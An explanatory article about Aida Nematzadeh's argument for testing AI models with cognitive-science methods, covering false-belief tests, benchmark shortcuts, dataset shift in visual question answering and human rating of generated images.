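# Aida Nematzadeh on testing AI models with methods from cognitive science

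## What does Nematzadeh argue, and where does the argument come from?

Aida Nematzadeh is a computer scientist at the AI lab Google DeepMind who studies how to test AI models. She argues that researchers should test these models much as psychologists test children, with tasks that isolate one ability and can't be solved by a shortcut. She also argues that a high score on a standard test does not by itself show understanding. She did most of the research behind these views with colleagues at DeepMind and at universities.

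Nematzadeh studied how children learn language before she began testing machines. According to AthNLP, a summer school in Athens on natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), she earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Toronto and held a postdoctoral position at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining DeepMind. In Toronto she wrote computer models of children's word learning. *A Cognitive Model of Semantic Network Learning* (Nematzadeh, Fazly and Stevenson, 2014) presented an algorithm that learns the meanings of words and gradually builds a network of the relations among them. *A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization* (Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson, 2015) modelled how children learn how broadly a new word applies. For example, a child who hears "dog" and sees a Dalmatian could take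 the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals in general.

Nematzadeh made the step from children to machines explicit in a tutorial she gave in 2019 with the language researchers Richard Futrell and Roger Levy. In the abstract, *Language Learning and Processing in People and Machines*, they wrote that excellent results on predefined language tasks had not produced systems that understand language in general settings. They recommended comparing such systems with human behaviour to find their limits. They also wrote that in 2018 the field had begun to shift from building models to creating datasets, because the existing tasks had become too easy for the models.

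The tutorial slides show that Nematzadeh, Futrell and Levy each took part of the subject. Futrell covered the evaluation of language software, and Nematzadeh covered how children learn. Small children cannot explain the grammar they know, so psychologists test them with made-up words. One of her slides describes four-year-olds who heard "The pig is pilking the horse" and could then use the verb in the passive, as in "The horse is being pilked by the pig." They had never heard that sentence, so they could not have been repeating it from memory. Near the end of her part, Nematzadeh asked whether AI models could pass such tests.

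### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One example is bAbI, a collection of 20 simple reasoning tasks that Facebook researchers released. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an item from it. Mary goes to the bathroom and then travels to the office, and the question is where she is now.

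A probe is a test that isolates one ability and holds the rest constant. In the DeepMind blog post *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2022) give the example of two pictures that a model can tell apart only if it can distinguish "catch" from "kick". The chance level is the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% if every item has two equally likely answers and 25% if every item has four. A score of 55% may therefore be poor or respectable, depending on the number of options.

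The remaining terms describe a model's training before the test. Pretraining is the first round of training, on a large general dataset such as three million captioned images from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as questions about photographs with the right answers. In a zero-shot test, the model gets no such examples. For instance, it has to find the photograph that matches the caption "Grey haired man in black and yellow tie" without having been trained on that task.

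This last difference matters because a model that does well after fine-tuning may owe its success to the extra examples, in which case its score reveals little about what it learned in pretraining. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) started from this problem in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, the research paper behind the blog post. Models that combine images and text had done impressively on tasks that rely on fine-tuning, and they wanted to know how good the pretrained models themselves were.

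### Four claims about testing

Nematzadeh set out most of her argument in *Leveraging Cognitive Science to Unravel the Complexities of Generative Models* (2024), a lecture at the Athens summer school. She noted that researchers can see what a generative model produces but often do not know what data went into it or how its makers designed it. She argued that they can study a model the way cognitive scientists have always studied people, by treating it as a black box, a system whose inner workings the observer cannot see, and designing tasks that bring out its behaviour.

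She offers this as an analogy, but a task that works on children may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists build their tasks on a good deal of knowledge about what any healthy four-year-old can see, hear and remember, and nobody has the same background knowledge about a new model. She does not always treat models as black boxes. Some of the results in the same lecture come from models whose training data the researchers had chosen themselves, which let them investigate why one model did better than another. When a company keeps the details of a model private, researchers can still test it from the outside.

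She next argues that a test should isolate a single ability. Her example in the lecture is the sentence "A person is riding a horse". In an ordinary image-retrieval test, the model ranks a collection of pictures by how well they fit the sentence. If only one picture contains a horse, the model can rank it first without understanding riding. In the probe she built with Hendricks, the model has to accept a picture that fits the sentence and reject one that does not. If both pictures contain a horse, a model that only looks for horses will fail.

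Control of this kind makes the test material much plainer than real language. Nematzadeh and colleagues accepted this drawback in their 2018 paper, which tested whether models could keep track of what the characters in a story believe. They deliberately kept the wording of the stories simple and uniform so that the scores would reflect reasoning rather than fluency.

There is no answer key for a picture generated by a model, so people have to judge whether it fits the request. Nematzadeh calls this human data the gold standard, but she also points out that researchers have no standard way of collecting it. They may ask raters to score a picture from 1 to 5, check the request word by word, answer yes-or-no questions, or choose the better of two pictures. Each method can go wrong differently. For the request "A wood carving of an owl", one set of yes-or-no questions asked whether there was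 a wood carving and whether it was made of wood. None asked whether the carving was of an owl, so raters could not record whether it showed the right subject.

One check on such data is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how much raters' judgements of the same item agree beyond chance. Nematzadeh reported in Athens that more detailed rating methods led to higher agreement and more consistent rankings of the models. She told the summer school that automatic scoring can replace human raters if reliable models exist to do it.

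Nematzadeh and four co-authors argued in the 2018 paper that a good score on a narrow test is not enough. They closed by warning that their own dataset was a diagnostic tool and that "good performance on similar toy tasks is not sufficient ...". They counted a model as successful only if it got more than 95% of the answers right across the whole set of tasks, and by their own account even that would not have settled whether it could reason.

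Their reason comes from how psychologists test children. In a well-known experiment, a girl called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who guesses between basket and box will be right half the time, so the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start. Only a child who answers all three questions correctly has plausibly followed the story. Nematzadeh and her co-authors complained that bAbI had no such safeguard, since a model had to answer only one question per item.

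Few researchers would dispute that one narrow score is not enough to show that a model has an ability. It is harder to say how much a good score should count and what else the model would have to do, and the 2018 paper gives no rule for deciding. It also leaves open how to interpret a failure, which can have causes other than lacking the ability, such as an awkward test format.

In her solo talks, Nematzadeh extends the argument beyond probes. In *On Evaluating Neural Representations* (Nematzadeh, 2022), a talk she gave in Gothenburg that April, she said the field needed better ways to find the strengths and weaknesses of pretrained models. She called for measuring models' real-world performance directly instead of relying on benchmarks, and for using strong baselines. A baseline is a simpler method run on the same test. If it scores nearly as well as the model, the test is less demanding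 than it seems. She also explained how to design datasets that probe particular capabilities.

These recommendations are in tension. A probe with carefully matched pictures is further from everyday use than most benchmarks, so a good result on it doesn't show how well a product will serve its users. But when a model fails in practice, a probe can show which ability is missing. A developer would therefore need both probes and tests of everyday use.

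She returned to the theme in *On Evaluating Neural Representations*, at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and tied it more closely to child development. Pretrained models learn passively from data collected in advance, whereas children also learn by interacting with other people. Nematzadeh planned to discuss which parts of language children can learn passively, and how far interaction requires theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to others. She named theory of mind, verbs and commonsense reasoning as difficult for existing models.

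Nematzadeh objects to how people interpret benchmark scores, not to benchmarks themselves. She has helped build several, including the 2018 dataset, the verb probe and a set of 1,386 prompts that test whether image generators can handle numbers. In Athens she used the number prompts to rank competing image generators. Her own tests are open to the same questions as everyone else's, including whether a model could pass them without the ability named in their titles.

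Nematzadeh's public argument is about measurement, not the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. She discussed similar subjects when she appeared on the Jay Shah Podcast on 23 October 2025, in the episode *Beyond Accuracy*: the evaluation of AI models, whether language models can understand numerical concepts, whether they learn theory of mind, and the use of language models as judges.

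### The 2020 workshop

Nematzadeh has also tried to bring the two research communities together. On 26 April 2020 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called "Bridging AI and Cognitive Science". The organisers were Nematzadeh and Jessica Hamrick of DeepMind, Kaylee Burns of Stanford, Emmanuel Dupoux of the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris, Alison Gopnik of Berkeley and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT.

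The organisers' joint description on the web page for ICLR's *Bridging AI and Cognitive Science (BAICS)* (2020) is mostly about the two fields' shared history. Early AI researchers took ideas from the study of human intelligence, and psychologists borrowed methods from AI to model the mind. The organisers discuss testing in one sentence, where they write that data from cognitive psychology had recently helped to measure how AI systems differ from people and to identify where they fail. Their complaint is that researchers from the two fields had few places to meet.

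ICLR's call for papers had two tracks. For the Research track, the organisers invited datasets that target one aspect of natural intelligence and demonstrations of AI systems failing where humans or animals succeed. Both fit Nematzadeh's argument closely. The organisers also invited AI systems whose design was inspired by natural intelligence, models of natural intelligence that use AI methods, and work on privacy and fairness. The Blue Sky Ideas track was for longer-term proposals, such as the order in which AI researchers should tackle cognitive tasks, or what cognitive science could learn from AI.

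Three of the organisers presented the opening slides, *Bridging AI & Cognitive Science* by Hamrick, Nematzadeh and colleagues. Hamrick told the history of the two fields, and Burns described what each had contributed to the other. Nematzadeh explained the programme and said the workshop came out of growing interest in work across the two fields and the success of a similar event at NeurIPS in 2017. Her first example of work for the Research track was "designing evaluation tasks inspired by behavioral data", and her second was using AI methods to model human cognition. The organisers had received 63 submissions and accepted 43, of which 23 became posters, 16 spotlights and 4 contributed talks.

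The workshop was thus a forum for exchange in both directions, and its 43 papers should not be counted as support for a campaign against benchmarks. People who had no part in the workshop also advocate testing machines with methods from psychology. In an August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained how researchers could probe AI by adapting the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

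In the opening session, Burns dealt most directly with testing. Under the heading that human behaviour helps to calibrate AI, she listed work from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence to the 2018 theory-of-mind study that she, Nematzadeh and Gopnik wrote with Erin Grant and Thomas Griffiths.

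## What did the false-belief tests show, and do tests made for children work on machines?

The 2018 theory-of-mind study is Nematzadeh's most direct attempt to give machines a test made for children. It starts from the Sally-Anne experiment, a false-belief task in which a child has to predict what someone whose belief no longer matches the facts will do. Sally did not see Anne move a marble from the basket to the box, so she should look for it in the basket. Nematzadeh and colleagues report that most children under three say she will look in the box, where the marble is. By age five, most children can reason about what other people believe.

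The two control questions, about where the marble is and where it was at the beginning, catch lucky guesses and show whether the child followed the story. A child who missed the move would still correctly answer "in the basket", because he would think the marble was still there. Asking where the marble is exposes this mistake. Asking where it was at the beginning shows whether he remembers the starting point, which he needs to work out what Sally believes. If he gets both control questions right but says that Sally will look in the box, he has followed the story, and his difficulty is probably with Sally's belief.

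Psychologists use a harder version of the test for beliefs about beliefs. In a 1985 experiment by Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer, children hear a story in which John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Mary goes home, and the ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way, the ice-cream man meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. The children are then asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. Six- and seven-year-olds can give the correct answer, which is the park.

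### The 2018 dataset

Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a program that generates short stories on these patterns. In their example, Anne and Sally enter the kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. The three story types differ in who sees what:

- In the true-belief story, Sally stays and sees Anne move the milk.
- In the false-belief story, Sally leaves before Anne moves the milk.
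- In the second-order false-belief story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and then leaves too, and Sally comes back. Sally now knows where the milk is, but Anne does not know that she knows.

Each story type can come with any of four questions, which gives twelve combinations.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
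| Reality: Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| First-order: Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Second-order: Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The two belief questions have different answers only in the last column. Sally has come back and seen the milk in the pantry, so she will look there. Anne left before Sally came back, so she thinks Sally will still try the fridge. These answers depend on the researchers' assumption that every container is transparent, so anyone who enters the room sees where everything is. The stories don't include this assumption. A model can learn it in training, but a first-time reader might reasonably say that Sally will try the fridge.

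A model with no notion of belief could still score 75% on this table. If it answered both belief questions with the milk's true location and got the other two questions right, it would fill in nine of the twelve cells correctly.

### The 2018 results

The researchers tested four neural networks, all far simpler than today's language models. The memory network stores the sentences of a story and gives more weight to those that resemble the question. The multiple observer model adds a separate memory for each character, containing only what that character witnessed. The entity network keeps a running record of people and things, and the relation network compares sentences in pairs. Each learned from 10,000 training examples.

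All four reached 100% on stories with a single episode. The researchers then combined several episodes into one story, as in bAbI, and put one question at the end.

| Model | One episode | Several episodes | Several episodes with distractor sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Multiple observer model | 100% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Entity network | 100% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
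| Relation network | 100% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

On the longer stories, none of the models passed the 95% mark. A model can also have a high average while doing very badly on one kind of question. If the twelve combinations count equally, a model that always fails one and gets the rest right still averages 91.7%, and the one it fails could be the Sally-Anne question. The memory network averaged 82.4% overall but answered only 17.3% of the first-order questions about false-belief stories correctly.

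The entity network fell short only on the memory questions, where it scored about 75%, so it failed the suite even though it passed all the belief questions. Nematzadeh and colleagues thought all the models shared an underlying weakness in keeping track of conflicting versions of the world, whether past and present or belief and fact. But the entity network's scores suggest that it kept a poor record of the past, not that it had trouble with beliefs.

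The researchers inserted distractors, irrelevant sentences such as "Phone rang", at random points in the test stories. Someone who understood the stories would have ignored them, but every model lost accuracy, and the relation network dropped from first place to last.

The memory network normally had room for 50 sentences. When the researchers cut this to 10, its score on the first-order question in false-belief stories rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. (They give the starting score as 5.1% here and 17.3% elsewhere, without explaining the difference.) The score rose because the smaller memory held two episodes at most, which removed most of the confusing material and made the hard test almost the same as the easy one, not because the model had become better at reasoning.

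### Full marks without theory of mind

A year later, three Facebook researchers, Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that a few simple rules could get perfect scores on these stories without tracking anyone's beliefs. They named the 2018 dataset among the flawed ones and ran their rules on both its single-episode and multi-episode stories.

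The rules work because the 2018 program used a fixed template for each story type. One rule answers "Where will Sally look for the milk?" by finding the last "exited" in the episode and giving the milk's most recent location before that word. If nobody leaves after the story first mentions the milk, the rule gives the milk's final location. In the false-belief story, the only exit comes before Anne moves the milk, so the rule gives the fridge. In the second-order story, the last exit comes after the move, so it gives the pantry. Both answers are correct, although the rule never checks who left. A similar rule based on the first "exited" answers the question about what Anne thinks. The rules scored 100% on both sets of stories.

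A regularity like this is a surface cue, which lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Nematzadeh and her co-authors had chosen the uniformity deliberately, and it made the rules possible. They were right to warn about toy tasks, but they had not noticed how little their own tasks required.

Le and colleagues still thought Sally-Anne stories were a promising way to test machines, and built a replacement called ToMi. They generated all the stories with one randomised program and selected equal numbers of each type, so that a model can no longer tell the type from the word "exited". They also added uninvolved characters and stray remarks such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen", shuffled the order in which characters move objects and leave, and varied whose beliefs the questions are about.

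They also changed the scoring. Nematzadeh and her co-authors had complained about bAbI's single questions, but they had also generated a separate story for each question. In ToMi, every story comes with six questions, and a model gets credit for the story only if it answers all six correctly. On this measure, the entity network scored 66.8%, the relation network 57.4%, the memory network 44.3% and the simple rules 36.5%. The relation network got 96.4% of first-order questions right when the character's belief was true and 10.4% when it was false.

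Le and colleagues also reran three of the models on the 2018 stories and got better scores than the original paper reports. Their memory network answered 98.6% of the first-order questions correctly, and most of its remaining errors were on memory questions. The original authors could not clearly explain the gap, but more thorough tuning may account for it. This makes the 2018 finding that the models could not reason about beliefs doubtful, because their failure partly depended on how the researchers had trained them. Even a perfect score, though, would not have shown theory of mind.

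### Language models on the same kind of task

Large language models can attempt these stories without special training. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks to rule out memorised answers. GPT-4 scored 75% in that study, about the level of six-year-olds, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

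Ullman had responded to an early version of Kosinski's study by making small changes to the stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 and several other models still predicted that Sam would think it held chocolate.

By 2026 the standard version had become too easy for the best models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave Sally-Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), and all three answered perfectly, including on beliefs about beliefs. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge of an object's location affect one's guess about where someone else will look. GPT-5 showed no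 sign of it, giving almost 100% probability to the place where the character would expect the object. The older GPT-4o was inconsistent.

Models still had trouble with altered stories. De Haan and colleagues wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes, and two of these tasks were not fully solved by any model. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The other task involved a transparent container, a situation assumed in the 2018 dataset.

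The same paper reprints an earlier study's scores on a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview, an older reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. It apparently answered as if characters were mistaken even when they had seen everything. A test with only false-belief stories would have given it a perfect score, so including true-belief stories in the 2018 dataset was a good idea despite the dataset's other faults.

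Smaller models do much worse. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download, using 192 versions of twelve stories. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's old and new locations as the next word. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably responded to whether the character had seen the object being moved. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The study left out the strongest commercial models, so its results do not conflict with GPT-5's. People also made many mistakes on these stories, so a mistake by a model does not by itself prove that it lacks theory of mind.

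GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may handle the altered stories better. But in October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described leading models' performance as brittle when testers change the format. It added that models that correctly state what someone believes do not always act accordingly.

### What a pass would mean

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same kind of computation. Their example is a program that looks up every product in a stored table, which gives the right answers but has not learned to multiply. In their reading, most researchers who credit models with theory of mind look at the answers, while those who deny it use altered stories to show that the process differs from people's. Both groups can be right. Hu and colleagues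 prefer to study the process because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

A test can also mislead researchers, whichever definition they prefer. A model may pass because a company has trained it on examples that earlier versions got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" the test. It may also pass by using general knowledge. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and Sally moved it to the bedroom, a model could guess that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there.

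Failures can also mislead, because altered stories are often more complicated and a model may fail because it has trouble reasoning about transparency or following a long text. People also do worse on altered stories than on the originals, though they still do better than the models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on the same items and adding control tasks for the other skills a story requires.

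These problems are worse for machines than for children. A four-year-old has not read descriptions of the Sally-Anne experiment, but a language model has probably seen many, and Claude recognised the plot even where it did not apply. A question that gives good evidence about a child can therefore give weak evidence about a model. Trott and colleagues point out that psychologists have long disputed the task's value for people too, because it probably draws on abilities other than theory of mind.

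In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that researchers should design new tests for machines. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from human cognition but accepts that parts of it may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute would keep the psychologists' methods but be careful about reusing their tests. She set out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her lecture at NeurIPS 2025, and published an article on them in AI Magazine in 2026, according to the list of *Academic Papers* on her website. In short, researchers should:

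1. watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines;
2. doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations;
3. vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up;
4. ask how a system arrives at its answers;
5. separate what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show;
6. study its errors and publish negative results.

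Her example for the second principle comes from research on babies. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants' preference switched to the other puppet. The original study's first author disputed this, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. In her essay, Mitchell describes such exchanges as common in psychology and rare in AI. The criticism of the 2018 dataset is an exception. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that, as a computer scientist, she never had to take a course in experimental methods.

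De Haan and colleagues argue for giving models credit when they pass, because they treat behaving as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it. In their view, models that fail altered stories often have the skill but use it unreliably. In one of their stories, Jake packs toys into a shoe box and writes a label that reads "nike shoes". Claude, with its reasoning mode off, said Jake would believe the box held shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The researchers suspect that the two unsolved tasks are hard because they require picturing a scene. They may be right, but Claude's remark about a "classic" task suggests more simply that it matched the story to a familiar plot.

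Tasks without a familiar plot are better evidence of what models can do. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to make someone else hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 21 points less often.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which a player does better by anticipating an opponent. One was rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters in place of the usual names, played against opponents that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and outperformed the human players, which it could not have done by recalling answers to the Sally-Anne false-belief test.

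But a model can win more points without understanding its opponent. In another of Sohail and colleagues' games, Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much more when it had to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

Researchers can also look inside the models, but according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), earlier work on theory of mind in language models was almost entirely about behaviour. One exception is a 2024 study, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models. They could read from the models' internal activity both what the character believed and what was true. Because the models represent the two versions of events separately, this is evidence against the idea that such models merely repeat a memorised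 answer. It does not establish that they reason about beliefs as people do, since information can be present in a network without determining its answer.

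## Do benchmark scores measure the skill they name?

The 2018 false-belief stories were a small, artificial test that a few simple rules could pass. Nematzadeh and her colleagues later found related faults in much larger benchmarks that many researchers were using to compare models. A score can be too high because a model has learned patterns specific to one dataset, or because the answer options reveal the right one. It can also be too low because the scoring rule rejects correct answers.

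### Learning the dataset instead of the task

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the plane?" Developers usually fine-tune the model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The test questions are new to the model, but they share the style, subjects and common answers of the training questions. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Agrawal, Kajić, Nematzadeh and colleagues instead trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, which is called an out-of-distribution test. Changing the dataset should make little difference to a model that has learned to answer questions about pictures in general.

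The team ran 128 experiments with two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, and five datasets. They swapped four of the datasets with one another. VQAv2 is the most widely used. GQA has computer-generated questions that often require several steps of reasoning. Visual Genome has no yes-or-no questions. VizWiz consists of photographs taken by visually impaired people and their questions about them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a version of ALBEF that writes its own answers.

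| Tested on | Trained on VQAv2 | Trained on GQA | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

Accuracy fell in every swap for both models. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, when ALBEF was trained on VQAv2 and tested on Visual Genome. Agrawal and colleagues report the largest drops on VizWiz. In their table, this holds when comparing the best substitute training set for each test. Training on VQAv2 lowered ALBEF's accuracy on VizWiz by 27 points, while the best substitute lowered accuracy on the other tests by 22 points or less. A poor substitute could cause a larger drop on another test, as on GQA, where accuracy fell from 64% to less than 23%.

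About 28% of VizWiz questions have no answer, because the photograph is too dark or blurred or misses the object. Models trained on VizWiz learned to reply "unanswerable" or "unsuitable", and did so for 64% of its questions. They also did so for 65% of Visual Genome questions, which should all have answers.

Agrawal and colleagues found that differences between the datasets' answers could not fully explain the drops. Some versions of the models can only choose from a fixed list of the most frequent answers in their training data. With the list from Visual Genome, a model could score at most 32.3% on VizWiz. But in every swap, the models scored at least 21.5 points below the highest possible score. The researchers also rescored the models using only questions whose answers were common in both datasets. ALBEF's smallest drop was still 5.4 points, and its drop on VizWiz after training on VQAv2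 shrank only from 27 points to 24.

Models' errors suggest that something other than the named skill affects their benchmark scores. In VQAv2, questions with the answer "chair" usually ask what someone is sitting on, but in GQA they ask what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT, trained on VQAv2, got 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQAv2 and 38% on GQA. After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, even if his head was bare.

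The fifth dataset, VQA-CP, tests for this habit of giving the usual answer. It contains the VQAv2 questions, rearranged so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The two models lost 22 to 26 points on it.

These results support the authors' conclusion that the models had mostly learned particular benchmarks. The results may not hold for today's models, since ViLBERT learned from about three million captioned images and ALBEF from at most 14 million. The authors suggested repeating the work with models trained on billions of images. Such a test is harder to design, because a model trained on much of the web may already have seen data like that in any public dataset.

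### Answering without the question

A model can also do well by using surface cues in the answer options. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021), which Nematzadeh also co-authored, looked for such cues in four multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without training it on the tasks.

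For each question, they calculated the probability Gopher assigned to each answer as a continuation of the text, averaged over the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They then repeated the calculation without the question. In one item, Tracy pays for a school trip and the model has to describe her as either "selfish" or "very generous". Without the story, there should be no way to tell which answer is right, so the model should score at chance on a well-made benchmark.

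| Benchmark | Chance level | Answers only | With the question | Points gained from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: how does a scene continue? | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande: what does a word refer to? | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 |
| Social IQa: how do people feel and react? | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 |
| PIQA: how do you do an everyday task? | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 |

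Gopher got its highest score on PIQA, but most of its advantage over guessing came from the answer choices alone. Its lower score on Social IQa, 50.2%, is better evidence of the skill that benchmark names, because Gopher did little better than chance without the question. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between scores with and without the question.

The gap doesn't directly measure common sense, though. A model that can pick the right answer without the question might also have understood the question, and on PIQA there were only 27 points left to gain. Some wrong answers are also absurd even without the question, and rejecting them takes a little knowledge of the world.

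Scores also depended on choices that have nothing to do with common sense. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompt and the formula for comparing answers, a smaller version of the model scored anywhere from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag. That gap is almost as large as the one between Gopher's scores with and without the question. Two laboratories could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model.

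HellaSwag remained in use with its cues still in place. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question text or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. About 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. Gemini marked 85% of the items as having implausible wrong answers and 8% as having more than one correct answer. One wrong answer is to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

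In the earlier study, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match the human score of about 95% on HellaSwag. Qwen 2.5 came close with 32 billion, scoring about 92% in the tests by Chizhov and colleagues. Unlike Gopher, it was shown all four endings at once, and some of the items may have been in its training data. It still scored about 70% without the question.

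### When the scoring is wrong

Visual question answering benchmarks usually score a model automatically by comparing its answer with answers people gave earlier. GQA and Visual Genome have one accepted answer per question. VQAv2 and VizWiz have ten human answers per question, and a model earns 0.3 points for each person who gave the same answer, up to a maximum of 1. The comparison is almost literal, so a model that answered "helmet" scored zero when the accepted answer was "helmets".

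Agrawal and colleagues had people check ViLBERT's answers. Five raters judged each answer, and it counted as correct if at least four accepted it. Accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. On most of the tests, it rose more when the model had trained on a different dataset from the one used to test it, because it had not been able to learn the expected wording. Human checking narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets but did not close it.

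Human rating also changed which version of ViLBERT scored higher. The version that chose its answers from a fixed list usually did better under automatic scoring, but the version that wrote its own answers did better on all four datasets when people judged them.

The human ratings were imperfect. The five raters split three to two on 32% of the questions, and the four-vote rule counted all of these answers as wrong, even those that three raters had accepted. Some questions made little sense, such as "What kind of furniture is playing a game?" In a few cases, human rating lowered the score because the benchmark's accepted answers were doubtful.

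Scoring errors also affect tests of current models. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, uses automatic tests to check models' solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorization can also make scores too high. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

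### How should people rate a picture?

Human judgement matters even more for image generators, because their pictures have no answer key. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with Nematzadeh as last-named author, compared the four rating methods she described in Athens. The team wrote or selected about 2,000 prompts, ran them through four image generators, and collected more than 100,000 ratings. Her claim that finer-grained methods give better data is based on this study.

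The researchers measured how closely the annotators agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Half of the prompts came from existing datasets. The researchers designed the other half to test 12 skills, such as counting or putting legible text in a picture. In her lecture, Nematzadeh showed only the agreement figures for the existing prompts.

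| Image generator | Existing prompts: word by word | Existing prompts: yes-or-no questions | Existing prompts: five-point scale | Designed prompts: word by word | Designed prompts: yes-or-no questions | Designed prompts: five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Muse | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
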